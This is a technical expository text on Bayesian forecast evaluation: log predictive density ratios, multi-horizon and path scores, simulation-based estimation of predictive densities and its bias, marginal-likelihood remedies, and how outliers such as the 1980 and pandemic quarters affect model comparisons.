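The statistician Mike West and various co-authors have used the summed difference at a fixed horizon in a series of papers, under the name log predictive density ratio, or LPDR. With the candidate's density in the numerator, it is

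$$\text{LPDR}(h)=\sum_{t}\ln\frac{p(y_{t+h}\mid y_{1:t},A)}{p(y_{t+h}\mid y_{1:t},B)}.$$

At $h=1$, the log predictive density ratio (LPDR) is the LPBF. *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* describes the LPDR as extending Bayes factors, which score only one-step forecasts, to longer horizons.

The paper applies the LPDR to six monthly US series: inflation, wages, unemployment, consumption, investment and the short-term interest rate. Five VARs with time-varying coefficients that differ only in their lags forecast all six series jointly from 2001 to 2015. The paper's own method, predictive synthesis, combines the five forecasts in a regression whose coefficients drift over time. The paper fits a separate regression for each horizon, so past errors at that horizon inform its coefficients. At 12 and 24 months ahead, the targets for most series are cumulative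 changes since the forecast date.

The table gives the lead of the synthesis over each VAR, in total nats over 180 months. A smaller number means a better VAR.

| Lags in the VAR (months) | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 119 | 446 |
| 1 to 3 | 31 | 367 | 462 |
| 1 to 12 | 104 | 535 | 490 |
| 1, 3, 6 and 9 | 34 | 463 | 808 |
| 1, 6 and 12 | 53 | 361 | 804 |

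One month ahead, the three-lag VAR is the best of the five models and beats the one-lag VAR by 46 nats. At longer horizons the one-lag VAR beats the three-lag VAR, by 248 nats at 12 months and 17 nats at 24 months. A researcher who chose between these two models by LPBF would have picked the worse one for forecasting a year ahead.

The synthesis's leads grow with the horizon, whereas the gap between good forecasters should shrink, as in the autoregression example. The VARs evidently forecast poorly at long horizons. Two years ahead, the mean squared error of the best VAR for inflation is three times that of the synthesis. The paper explains that such models are fitted using one-step likelihoods and do not carry forecasts forward accurately, while a separate synthesis for each horizon can correct the bias and the stated uncertainty at that horizon. Each column uses a different benchmark, so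 the numbers are comparable only within a column.

*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) applies the measure to one-year-ahead forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, with an equal-weight average of the panel as the benchmark. For inflation, versions of the paper's method lead the benchmark by 26 to 31 nats. One leads by 27 nats even though its root mean squared error is 9 percent larger than the benchmark's.

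### Putting the odds back in

Pajor and colleagues looked for a measure of longer-horizon forecasts that keeps the link to Bayesian odds. They write $k$ for the horizon. Suppose the training sample ends in period $T$. A forecaster observes the next $s$ outcomes one at a time and then forecasts $k$ periods further ahead. The predictive Bayes factor of order $(k,s)$ compares how probable two models made everything she has been scored on:

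$$B(k,s)=\underbrace{\frac{p(y_{T+s+k}\mid y_{1:T+s},A)}{p(y_{T+s+k}\mid y_{1:T+s},B)}}_{k\text{-step forecast}}\times\underbrace{\prod_{l=1}^{s}\frac{p(y_{T+l}\mid y_{1:T+l-1},A)}{p(y_{T+l}\mid y_{1:T+l-1},B)}}_{\text{updating}}$$

This is a Bayes factor because each model's densities multiply to a joint density of the first $s$ outcomes and the outcome $k$ periods later. Multiplying the odds at the end of the training sample by this factor gives the odds after seeing those outcomes. When $k=1$, it is the ordinary predictive Bayes factor for $s+1$ periods.

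Pajor and colleagues compute it for every $s$ from 0 to $n$ and average the logarithms. The average splits into two parts. The average log ratio of the $k$-step forecasts measures the models' relative forecasting ability at that horizon, and the average log of the updating factors measures how much the intervening data have changed the odds.

Their first hypothetical example starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favor of model 1. Every one-step forecast then favors model 2 by a factor of 10.

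| Outcomes observed before the forecast ($s$) | Ratio of $k$-step densities | Updating factor | Odds for model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Average of base-10 logs | 0.25 | −1.5 | −0.95 |

The logarithms are to base 10, so multiplying by 2.3 converts them to nats. Adding the two averages to the log of the starting odds, 0.30, gives −0.95. The paper treats the 0.25 as a sign that model 2 is better at $k$-step forecasting, but by its own definition a positive log ratio favors model 1. The geometric mean of the ratio of model 1's $k$-step densities to model 2's was 1.8. In this example, therefore, model 1 does better at the longer horizon and model 2 does much better in the updating.

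In their second example, the two models' one-step forecasts are equally good, so the updating factors are all 1 and the rise in the average log odds from 0.30 to 0.55 is due entirely to the $k$-step forecasts.

### A test with a known true model

Pajor and colleagues also simulated two data sets, so that they knew which model was true. Each has three related variables, with 175 periods for training and 100 for evaluation, and they scored forecasts one to eight periods ahead. In both, two long-run relationships pull the variables back together when they drift apart. In the second, the size of the shocks also changes randomly over time.

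The table shows the second data set, with the paper's figures converted to nats. The single-horizon columns give the true model's lead per forecast, and the last column gives the joint measure, which includes the updating.

| Rival model | 1 period ahead | 4 ahead | 6 ahead | 8 ahead | Joint measure, range over horizons 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the long-run relationships | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 17.4 to 18.0 |
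| Assumes constant volatility | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 7.6 to 7.8 |
| Uses a GARCH-type volatility with Student-t shocks | 0.15 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 3.2 to 3.4 |

Leaving out the long-run relationships worsens forecasts more at longer horizons, as in the earlier example, where the random walk did not return to the mean. Assuming constant volatility worsens forecasts most at one period ahead, since today's volatility is a poor guide to volatility in the distant future.

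The GARCH-type model scored slightly higher than the true model at horizons of four, five and six periods. In the first data set, where volatility was constant, a model with randomly changing volatility scored higher than the true model at horizons of five to eight, by at most 0.005 nats per forecast. Each process was simulated only once, so chance could easily explain gaps this small. The true model's parameters also have to be estimated, so even its expected score need not be the highest. The true model ranked first on the joint measure in both data sets and at all eight horizons.

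This success depends mostly on the one-step forecasts. If $d_l$ is the difference in log scores for the $l$-th one-step forecast, collecting the terms of the average updating effect gives

$$\sum_{l=1}^{n}\frac{n+1-l}{n+1}\,d_l.$$

The weights on the one-step differences range from almost 1 for the first to $1/(n+1)$ for the last. They add up to $n/2$, while the weights on the $k$-step differences add up to 1. If $n$ is 100, the one-step differences have 50 times the total weight of the $k$-step differences. The joint measure is thus close to an LPBF that gives more weight to early periods, and changing the horizon hardly affects it.

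Model rankings also change with the forecast horizon for US data on unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Pajor and colleagues compared 17 models on forecasts from 2002 to 2015. One quarter ahead, a model with GARCH-type volatility and Student-t shocks was best, and a model with a single random volatility factor ranked eleventh. Eight quarters ahead, the random-volatility model was best and the GARCH-type model ranked eighth. At that horizon, the GARCH-type model gave the observed values a lower predictive density than the random-volatility model in 33 of 49 forecasts. The rank correlation between the one-quarter and eight-quarter rankings was 0.44.

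Under the joint measure, the GARCH-type model ranked first at every horizon, and the rank correlation was 0.995. At eight quarters it trailed the random-volatility model by 0.19 nats per forecast but led by 6.4 nats in the updating effect, which gave it a net lead of 6.2 nats. In the Polish data, one model also ranked first at every horizon on the joint measure, while another ranked first from four quarters onwards on the $k$-step scores alone.

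Pajor and colleagues prefer the joint measure for overall model comparison. This is sensible for somebody who believes that one of the models is true. A true model is true at every forecast horizon, so the odds should depend on all the data. The one-step forecasts also supply most of the evidence, since even the true model gains very little at long horizons. But the LPBF itself gives such a person the odds more directly.

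A central bank that needs inflation forecasts two years ahead, and doubts that any of its models is true, wants the model that comes closest to the truth at that horizon. The LPDR at eight quarters estimates which model that is. Using the joint measure, the bank would have chosen the GARCH-type model, whose eight-quarter forecasts scored worse than those of seven others. However, differences between models can be small at long horizons and the forecasts overlap, so 49 forecasts may not be enough for the LPDR to identify the best model reliably.

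### Scoring the whole path

A forecaster can also give a joint density for the next $k$ periods, which describes the whole path and not just its end. *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* distinguishes these path forecasts from forecasts of individual future periods and notes that users often need path forecasts for totals, such as a shop's sales over several weeks.

The distribution of a total over several periods depends on how the periods move together. In the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, the sum of the next four quarters' deviations has a standard deviation of 4.3. A forecaster who had the correct density for each quarter but treated the quarters as independent would calculate 2.6. This forecaster would score as well as the correct forecast at each single horizon, but would lose an average of 0.35 nats on the four-quarter total and 1.03 nats on the joint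 density of the four quarters.

By the same probability rule as before, the log score of a path is the sum of the one-step log scores over its $k$ periods. If a researcher scores an eight-quarter path every eight quarters, the differences in score between two models add up to exactly their LPBF. If she scores a new eight-quarter path every quarter, nearly every one-step difference enters the total eight times. The total is then about eight times the LPBF, and exponentiating it greatly exaggerates the odds.

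*Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) uses this idea to monitor models. It computes a Bayes factor from the joint density of the latest $k$ observations given all earlier ones, so a researcher can see which model has done better recently.

A good path score therefore doesn't guarantee good long-range forecasts. For example, compared with a forecaster who gives the unconditional distribution for every quarter and treats the quarters as independent, the random walk scores 0.46 nats higher per one-step forecast, and so 3.7 nats higher on the joint density of the next eight quarters. But it scores 0.34 nats lower on the density of the eighth quarter alone. Its path score is higher because it gets the dependence between neighbouring quarters nearly right. That dependence matters for forecasting the shape of a recession, for example, but not for forecasting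 only where inflation will be in two years.

A researcher can also score part of a forecast path instead of a single horizon or the full path. Warne, Coenen and Christoffel show in *Predictive likelihood comparisons with DSGE and DSGE-VAR models* how to compute the predictive likelihood of any subset of the variables, and the subset can differ from one horizon to the next. Their method treats everything outside the subset as missing data. A central bank could use it to score inflation one and two years ahead jointly while ignoring the other quarters and variables.

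Lavine, Lindon and West (2019), in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*, argue that the purpose of the forecast should determine the score. They warn that a model with excellent one-step scores "may be hopeless for multi-step ahead forecasting". They give each model a weight proportional to

$$\text{prior weight}\times e^{\tau s},$$

where $s$ is the model's score on whatever task the forecaster cares about and $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how strongly past scores affect the weights. If $s$ is the sum of one-step log scores and $\tau$ is 1, the weights are ordinary Bayesian model probabilities. With a sum of eight-quarter scores, they are weights for an eight-quarter forecasting task and do not measure how likely each model is to be true. The choice of $\tau$ then becomes a matter of judgment. A value below 1 would be a natural choice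 for overlapping forecasts, because it offsets some of the repeated influence of a single shock.

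## Computing predictive densities from simulation

The comparisons so far have mostly treated each predictive density as known. Most Bayesian models have no formula for it, so it has to be estimated from simulated draws. The estimate contains random error, which carries over into the LPBF and tends to be largest for the surprising outcomes that matter most to the comparison.

### The standard recipe

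Scoring one model's one-step-ahead forecast for one period takes four steps:

1. Simulate posterior draws of the parameters, using only the data available at the forecast date. If volatility changes over time, each draw also includes a simulated value of next period's volatility.
2. For each draw, compute the density that the model gives to the actual outcome.
3. Average these densities over all the draws.
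4. Take the logarithm of the average.

The order of the last two steps matters. In the earlier example, the three draws implied mean inflation of 2.2, 2.7 and 3.2 percent. The average density at an outcome of 6.0 percent was 0.0033, and its logarithm is −5.71. Averaging the three log densities instead gives −6.45, which is not the log score of any forecast the model makes.

In large models the densities in step 2 can be so small that a computer rounds them to zero. Programmers avoid this by working with log densities, subtracting the largest one from all of them before averaging and adding it back at the end.

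The recipe needs a new posterior simulation for every forecast date, so 200 quarters of evaluation require 200 simulations for each model. *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs* (Gustafsson and Villani, 2025) replaces these simulations with a fast optimization that finds a simple distribution close to the posterior. Each optimization starts from the previous date's solution. In a test on 100 simulated observations, full posterior simulation gave probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 for one, two and three lags in a VAR, and the approximation gave 0.64, 0.20 and 0.16. With a vague prior, however, the approximation understated the uncertainty about the long-run means.

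### When the model only produces simulated outcomes

Step 2 requires a formula for the density given the parameters. Sometimes there isn't one, for example when the forecast is for the largest of several variables. The researcher can still simulate an outcome from each parameter draw, but then has to estimate the density from a few thousand simulated outcomes.

One way to compute a predictive density from simulated outcomes is to fit a normal distribution with their mean and standard deviation. Another is a kernel density estimate, which places a narrow bell curve on every simulated outcome and averages the curves. The researcher chooses the width of the curves, called the bandwidth.

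The supplement by Krüger and colleagues surveys how published studies computed log scores from posterior simulation. About 30 used the standard recipe, 7 used a fitted normal distribution, and 6 used kernel density estimates. Some of the other studies could presumably have used the standard recipe, because Krüger and colleagues found that the required formula was available in the clear majority of applications they examined.

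The methods are judged by consistency. A method is consistent for a score if the expected score of its approximate density approaches that of the exact density as the number of draws grows.

| Method | Sufficient conditions for consistency under the log score |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | The outcome lies in a bounded interval, the predictive density is continuous and positive there, and the density given any parameter value is continuous |
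| Kernel density estimate | All of the above, plus technical conditions on the bell curve, the bandwidth and the dependence between draws |
| Fitted normal | The predictive density is itself normal |

A normal or Student-t forecast has positive density at every real number, so it violates the bounded-interval condition. Krüger and colleagues believe that the standard method is consistent under weaker conditions, but they could not prove it. The conditions for kernel estimates are hard to check in practice. The CRPS is much less demanding because it needs only the raw simulated outcomes, without smoothing, and a predictive distribution with a finite mean.

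In their simulation, the true predictive distribution was a Student-t with 14 degrees of freedom, and successive draws were correlated, as they usually are in practice. Over 1,000 repetitions, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each approximation and the true distribution. The standard method with 50 parameter draws had a smaller median divergence than a kernel estimate from 20,000 simulated outcomes. Under the CRPS, it needed 150 draws to beat the kernel estimate.

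They found the same pattern in forecasts of US GDP growth for 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014. The model was an autoregression that switches between high and low volatility. They ran 16 separate simulations for every quarter, so differences between the runs' average scores came only from simulation noise. The standard method's scores varied least at every number of draws and also tended to be better. With few draws, the kernel estimate's scores differed substantially from one run to the next.

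Kernel estimates do badly in the tails. Suppose, for example, that the predictive density is a standard normal and the largest of 10,000 simulated outcomes is 3.85. The usual rule gives a bandwidth of 0.168. If the actual outcome is 5, it lies almost seven bandwidths beyond the largest simulated value, and the estimated log score is about −32. The exact value is −13.4. Doubling the bandwidth changes the estimate to about −15, so the estimated score depends mainly on the bandwidth, which is not part of the forecast.

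Many researchers also thin their draws, keeping only every tenth draw, for example, to reduce the correlation between them. About a quarter of the surveyed studies reported doing so. Krüger and colleagues found that using all 40,000 draws was always better than keeping every tenth. The loss from thinning was modest for the standard method but large for kernel estimates.

### What a fitted normal discards

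A fitted normal keeps only the mean and variance of the predictive distribution. Suppose a candidate model has Student-t shocks with 5 degrees of freedom, a benchmark has normal shocks, and their forecasts have the same mean and standard deviation. If the outcome is five standard deviations from the mean, the candidate's log predictive density should be 6 nats higher. Replacing both forecasts with fitted normals makes them identical, so the difference is zero in every period. A researcher who adds heavy tails or skewness to a model and then scores it this way cannot tell whether the addition helped.

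Krüger and colleagues show that the log score of a fitted normal distribution ranks models the same way as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which depends only on the forecast's mean and variance. This score is proper but not strictly proper, since a forecast with the right mean and variance but the wrong shape has the same expected score as the true distribution.

The average loss from using a fitted normal can still be small. In the simulation by Krüger and colleagues, the predictive distribution has only slightly heavy tails, and the fitted normal loses about 0.004 nats per forecast if outcomes come from that distribution. Nearly all models with changing volatility also keep most of their advantage, because the fitted variance still changes from one period to the next. Krüger and colleagues therefore suggest that the inconsistency may not be a serious problem in practice, and they cite similar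 empirical findings by Warne, Coenen and Christoffel. A fitted normal is a reasonable shortcut for comparing means and variances, but it is unsuitable when the models differ mainly in their tails, as normal and Student-t versions of the same VAR do.

### Forecasters who issue only samples or quantiles

Researchers who use somebody else's forecast often don't have access to the model. Weather services run a physical model perhaps 10 to 50 times from slightly different starting points and publish the resulting ensemble. Some users fit a normal distribution to it. Even if the ensemble members come from exactly the right normal distribution, estimating its mean and variance from 10 members lowers the log predictive density by an average of 0.15 nats per forecast, compared with 0.02 for 50 members. A comparison of two ensembles of different sizes would therefore favor the larger one even if their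 physical models were equally good. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a correction for this bias.

For samples from an unknown distribution, the software package described in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) computes a log score only through a kernel density estimate. The documentation of a later extension, *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), recommends the CRPS instead, particularly for small samples, because this log score is sensitive to the bandwidth.

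Forecasters who publish only quantiles leave the tails undefined. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes a US forecast hub to which teams submitted COVID-19 forecasts as 23 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. The log score for an outcome beyond the 99th percentile depends on how the evaluator distributes the last 1 percent of probability. The table compares three tail assumptions for an outcome of 5 and a forecast whose quantiles match those of a standard normal.

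| Assumed shape above the 99th percentile | Log score |
|---|---|
| Normal | −13.4 |
| Exponential | −10.8 |
| Power law | −9.1 |

All three densities are consistent with everything the forecaster reported, and their heights match at the 99th percentile, but their log scores differ by up to 4.3 nats. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) rejects the log score for this reason and uses the weighted interval score, a proper score for quantile forecasts.

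The problem is worse for time-series foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many series to forecast new ones. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for such models, each forecast consists of nine quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, a fifth of outcomes fall outside this range, where any log score would depend on an assumed tail. The benchmark uses an approximate CRPS, which needs no assumption about the tails. It can also score models that give only a single number, whose CRPS is the absolute error. Under the log score, a forecast that puts all its probability on one number scores minus infinity unless that number is exactly right.

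Nine quantiles can also be too few for simpler questions. *When, Not How Much* (2026) uses them to estimate the probability of a positive value in a series that is often zero. If a forecast's 10th percentile is positive, the estimate takes its highest possible value, so this method cannot rank such forecasts against each other.

Machine-learning systems that generate images or text usually return only samples. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes research on scores suited to a limited number of samples as still at an early stage.

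A machine-learning forecaster can avoid density estimation by giving probabilities for a fixed set of bins. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to forecast seven US economic series. Because they had only 231 quarters of real training data, they drew 90 percent of each training batch from 10 million quarters simulated from an economic model. They divided each variable's range into ten bins at the deciles of the training data, and the network gives a probability to each bin. The log score is the logarithm of the probability of the bin that contains the outcome.

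Chib and colleagues scored the forecasts on 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025. The transformers had a higher predictive log likelihood than a VAR for most of the seven variables. But the lowest and highest bins are unbounded, so the score is the same for a mild recession and a collapse in output if both fall in the bottom bin. A model with badly wrong tails could score well, even over a period that includes the pandemic.

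### Why the estimated log score is too low on average

Even the standard recipe systematically underestimates the log score. The average in step 3 is an unbiased estimate of the predictive density, which means that it is right on average over many repeated simulations. But its logarithm is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. For example, suppose half of all simulations give half the true density and the other half give one and a half times the true density. These estimates average to the true density, but the errors in the log score are −0.693 and +0.405, which average −0.144.

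For a large number of draws, if $p$ is the true density and $\hat p$ its estimate,

$$\text{bias of }\ln\hat p\approx-\frac{\text{Var}(\hat p)}{2p^2},\qquad \text{Var}(\ln\hat p)\approx\frac{\text{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}.$$

The log of a simulated density estimate has a bias of about minus half its variance, so noisier estimates are also more biased. Both the bias and the variance depend on the simulation error relative to the density, so they can be large in the tails, where the density is tiny.

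Suppose inflation shocks have a standard deviation of 1, and the posterior for the model's mean is normal around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the outcome is 5, a draw with a high mean gives it a much higher density than a typical draw does. The draws that contribute most to the average density have means near 1, two posterior standard deviations above the centre. Only 2.3 percent of draws are that high or higher, so the estimate depends on how many of them the simulation happens to produce.

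Gustafsson and Villani derive a formula for this normal case in their 2026 paper on outliers. The last column of the table gives the number of independent draws needed, according to this formula, to reduce the standard error of the log score to 0.1 nats.

| Outcome, in shock standard deviations from the forecast mean | Mean of the draws that contribute most | Share of draws at least that high | Independent draws needed |
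|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 21% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 12% | 240 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 2,800 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.07% | 520,000 |

The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the square of the distance. Posterior draws are usually correlated, so a researcher needs more of them than the table lists.

The number of draws needed also grows with the number of variables. If the model forecasts 20 variables with the same relative uncertainty about each mean, scoring even a typical outcome takes about 4,100 draws, more than the model with one variable needs for a five-standard-deviation shock.

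More data help because they reduce parameter uncertainty. If the posterior standard deviation of the mean is 0.1 instead of 0.5, about 27 draws are enough for an outcome of 5. But large economic models have many parameters and are estimated from short histories, so their parameter uncertainty remains high.

Another problem arises when the mean and variance are both unknown. The exact predictive density in the normal model is then a Student-t, but the standard method approximates it with a finite number of normal densities, which all fall off faster than the Student-t far enough from the centre. Gustafsson and Villani ran 50 simulations of 100 draws each with five data points. The estimated densities all looked accurate on an ordinary scale, but on a log scale their tails differed widely and were mostly below the true density.

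Where the model allows it, averaging over the variance analytically replaces the normal densities with Student-t ones and substantially reduces the error. *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* found a similar improvement from averaging over changing coefficients analytically.

These simulation errors don't cancel in an LPBF because they differ between models. If the benchmark has normal shocks and the candidate has Student-t shocks, an extreme outcome biases the benchmark's estimated log predictive density sharply downward and the candidate's only slightly. This bias adds to the penalty the benchmark already receives for assigning the outcome a very low density, so the simulation exaggerates the candidate's lead.

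Simulation error does not always matter. *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models* (2026) applies the standard method to 200 simulated epidemics in each of 16 scenarios and leaves simulation error out of its uncertainty estimates, treating it as negligible compared with the differences between epidemics. Economists, however, have only one history to score, and a single quarter can decide a comparison.

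### The third quarter of 1980

Gustafsson and Villani demonstrate this with a three-variable VAR of US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. They use 43 quarters from 1959 to 1969 as the training sample and score the 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019, so the pandemic does not affect the results.

They used the total log score to choose the model's overall shrinkage, a number that sets how far the coefficients can move from their prior values. A smaller number keeps them closer to those values. They repeated the whole exercise five times with different random numbers, using 5,000 draws for every quarter. Both methods used the same data and model.

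| Shrinkage chosen with | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Their method | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The value chosen with the standard procedure depended more on the random numbers than on the data, and a researcher who ran the procedure only once would have had no sign of this.

Much of the noise came from a single observation, the third quarter of 1980, when the federal funds rate was far below the model's forecast. Gustafsson and Villani re-estimated the log score for that quarter 200 times. The estimates varied enormously, and most were well below the value from their own method, as the bias formula predicts.

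Raising the number of draws to 20,000 reduced the spread only a little, and estimates for that quarter still differed by as much as 4 to 5 nats. A gap of that size changes the odds between two models by a factor of 55 to 150, which many statisticians would call strong evidence.

Replacing the normal shocks by Student-t shocks with 5 degrees of freedom made the standard recipe stable for that quarter, because the heavier tails gave the outcome a reasonable density under most draws. Researchers still need a better method, though, because they can't measure how much better the Student-t version is without an accurate score for the normal one.

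### Using two marginal likelihoods

Their remedy uses the chain rule to write the total log score as the log marginal likelihood of all the data minus that of the training data. Estimating both terms takes two posterior simulations instead of 200, so an LPBF between two models takes four.

One way to estimate a marginal likelihood is a method that the economist Siddhartha Chib published in 1995. Bayes' rule says that the posterior density of the parameters is the likelihood times the prior density, divided by the marginal likelihood. Rearranging it gives

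$$p(y_{1:t})=\frac{p(y_{1:t}\mid\theta^*)\,p(\theta^*)}{p(\theta^*\mid y_{1:t})},$$

which holds for any parameter value $\theta^*$. The two terms on top have formulas, so the computer only has to estimate the posterior density at $\theta^*$. If $\theta^*$ is near the peak of the posterior, many draws fall close to it and the estimate is accurate.

Dividing the expression for period $t$ by the one for period $t-1$ shows why an outlier does little harm:

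$$p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=p(y_t\mid\theta^*,y_{1:t-1})\,\frac{p(\theta^*\mid y_{1:t-1})}{p(\theta^*\mid y_{1:t})}$$

The outcome's density appears only in the first factor, which the computer calculates exactly. In the earlier example, the outcome of 5 moves the centre of the posterior for the mean from 0 to 1 and reduces its variance from 0.25 to 0.2. At $\theta^*=1$, the log density of the outcome is −8.92, and the log posterior density is −2.23 before the outcome and −0.11 after it. The log score is therefore −8.92 − 2.23 + 0.11, or about −11.03, the same value the predictive density gives. The simulation would only have to estimate the two posterior densities, at a point where there are plenty of draws.

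Chib's method applies to models that a Gibbs sampler can estimate by drawing one block of parameters at a time from known distributions. For other models, Gustafsson and Villani use bridge sampling, which compares the posterior draws with draws from a simpler distribution fitted to them. They also try the Laplace approximation, which replaces simulation with two optimizations. It is very fast, and it is often accurate unless the training sample is small.

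They compared the methods on the VAR with Student-t shocks, where the standard recipe should do relatively well. Each of 50 runs used 2,000 draws per simulation.

| Method | Average total log score | Standard deviation across runs | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | −921.34 | 0.54 | 27.0 |
| Two marginal likelihoods, Chib's method | −921.22 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| Two marginal likelihoods, bridge sampling | −921.20 | 0.09 | 470.5 |

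The standard recipe's average is 0.12 to 0.14 nats below the other two. This is close to the bias formula's prediction of 0.146, which is half the recipe's variance across runs. If the estimates for two models were this noisy, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.76 nats from simulation alone. Bridge sampling was the most precise method but very slow, and nearly all of its time went on the general-purpose sampler that produced the draws.

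Gustafsson and Villani also tested marginal likelihoods on a problem where the exact answer is known, predicting the record time for each of 35 Scottish hill races from the other 34. Popular software simulates once using all the data, reweights the draws to imitate leaving a race out, and flags the races for which the reweighting is unreliable. It flagged an average of 2.4 races per run, and the usual advice is to re-estimate each of them with the standard method. When Gustafsson and Villani followed this advice, the scores of two models with different priors overlapped across 400 runs, so the preferred model depended on the random numbers. Re-estimating the flagged races with marginal likelihoods separated the two models clearly.

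### When the standard recipe is still the better choice

For a single ordinary period, the standard method is usually less noisy than taking the difference between two marginal likelihoods, because its estimate contains one simulation error instead of two independent ones. In the Student-t VAR, Gustafsson and Villani found that the standard method's estimates varied less for individual quarters in 1980.

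The standard recipe runs a separate simulation for each period, so its errors accumulate over a long evaluation sample, whereas the error of the difference stays about the same. The standard deviations in the table imply a variance over 200 quarters of 0.29 for the standard recipe, or about 0.0015 per quarter, and 0.02 for Chib's method. If every quarter contributed equally to the standard recipe's variance, Chib's method would be more precise for samples longer than about 13 quarters.

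The standard recipe also gives a score for every period, which a researcher needs to plot the running LPBF or to see which quarters contribute most to it. She can leave out the pandemic by dropping the terms for those quarters from the sum. With marginal likelihoods, she needs two more estimates for each excluded stretch, one at its start and one at its end. A sensible compromise is to repeat the standard recipe with different random numbers and switch to marginal likelihoods for the few periods where the estimates disagree.

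The chain rule applies only to one-step-ahead forecasts of all the model's variables jointly, from an estimation sample that grows by one period at a time. It doesn't give the score for inflation alone, for forecasts eight quarters ahead, or for a model re-estimated on a rolling window. It also fails if the researcher uses the data available on each forecast date, because revisions change earlier observations.

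Finally, the marginal likelihoods have to be accurate, and they are harder to estimate in models with very many parameters or an irregular posterior. The standard method also gets worse as models grow, and Gustafsson and Villani leave open which method is more reliable for the largest models.

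## Outliers, near misses and the tails

Simulation noise made forecasts for the third quarter of 1980 hard to score. More accurate computation removes the noise, but one surprising outcome can decide a comparison even when both forecasters' densities are exact. The log score also depends only on the density at the outcome, so a forecast that put most of its probability near the outcome can score as badly as one that put it far away. Forecasters disagree about whether these properties are faults, and some prefer other scores.

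### One outcome against forty

Suppose outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidate forecast is exactly this distribution, and the benchmark has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2. The candidate gains an average of 0.318 nats per period, or about 12.7 nats over 40 periods. If the next outcome is 6, the candidate loses 12.8 nats in that one period, and the LPBF returns to about zero.

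The candidate can gain at most 0.69 nats (ln 2) in any period, because its density is never more than twice the benchmark's, but its losses have no limit. The loss grows roughly with the square of the outcome, from 5.3 nats for an outcome of 4 to 36.8 nats for an outcome of 10.

A forecaster who gives the outcome zero density gets a log score of minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. This would happen if she announced that inflation was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5 percent and it turned out to be 5.1. Normal and Student-t densities are positive everywhere, but a histogram with an empty bin gives some outcomes no probability. A simple protection is to mix in a little of a wider forecast. Giving the benchmark's distribution a weight of 1 percent would lower the candidate's log score by at most 0.01 nats per period, or 0.4 nats over 40 periods, and the candidate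 could then never lose more than 4.6 nats (ln 100) to the benchmark on a single outcome.

The usual reply to complaints about outliers is that a forecaster who called an event nearly impossible should be penalized when it happens. An outcome at least 6 away from zero has a probability of about one in 500 million under the candidate and about one in 370 under the benchmark, so observing one is strong evidence against the candidate.

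This reply is convincing if we want to know which model better describes the data, including the tails, but less convincing about the size of the penalty. A few hundred quarters of data are too few to estimate the probability of a six-standard-deviation shock, so the density at 6 comes almost entirely from the modeller's choice of a normal distribution. With a Student-t distribution of the same variance and 5 degrees of freedom, the candidate would have lost 2.3 nats instead of 12.8. The reply is also little help to someone who wants the better forecast for ordinary periods, when the candidate was clearly ahead.

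### The pandemic months

*Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used predictive Bayes factors to compare five Bayesian VARs of 16 monthly US series over the first year of the pandemic, from March 2020 to February 2021. The baseline model allows persistent changes in volatility. The best model added rare, large outliers that raise volatility for one month only, and it beat the baseline by a wide margin. With March to June 2020 left out, the two models scored about the same.

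The outliers also affected later forecasts. The baseline's estimate of payroll growth volatility rose from below 10 to nearly 60 in April 2020 and was still around 20 in September, and its forecasts at each date assumed that the current level would last. A version that also allowed frequent small outliers had an even higher estimate for April, about 90, but nearly all of the increase was in its temporary component. The lasting component peaked at about 12, so this version's forecast intervals were much narrower than the baseline's.

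Carriero and colleagues also treated the outliers as missing data during estimation, while still scoring the forecasts against them. This kept the forecast distributions narrow, and the model scored about 950 nats below the baseline over the 12 months. Removing extreme months from the estimation sample is therefore very different from removing them from the evaluation sample. A forecaster who removes them only from the estimation sample will have narrow densities when the next extreme month arrives.

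A few months can also reverse a ranking. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023) compares a VAR of three US variables with a VAR of 15. The table shows the small model's mean absolute error for unemployment divided by the large model's, so a value below 1 means the small model was more accurate.

| Forecast horizon | July 2001 to July 2021 | July 2001 to December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.86 | 1.01 |
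| One quarter | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| One year | 0.24 | 1.12 |

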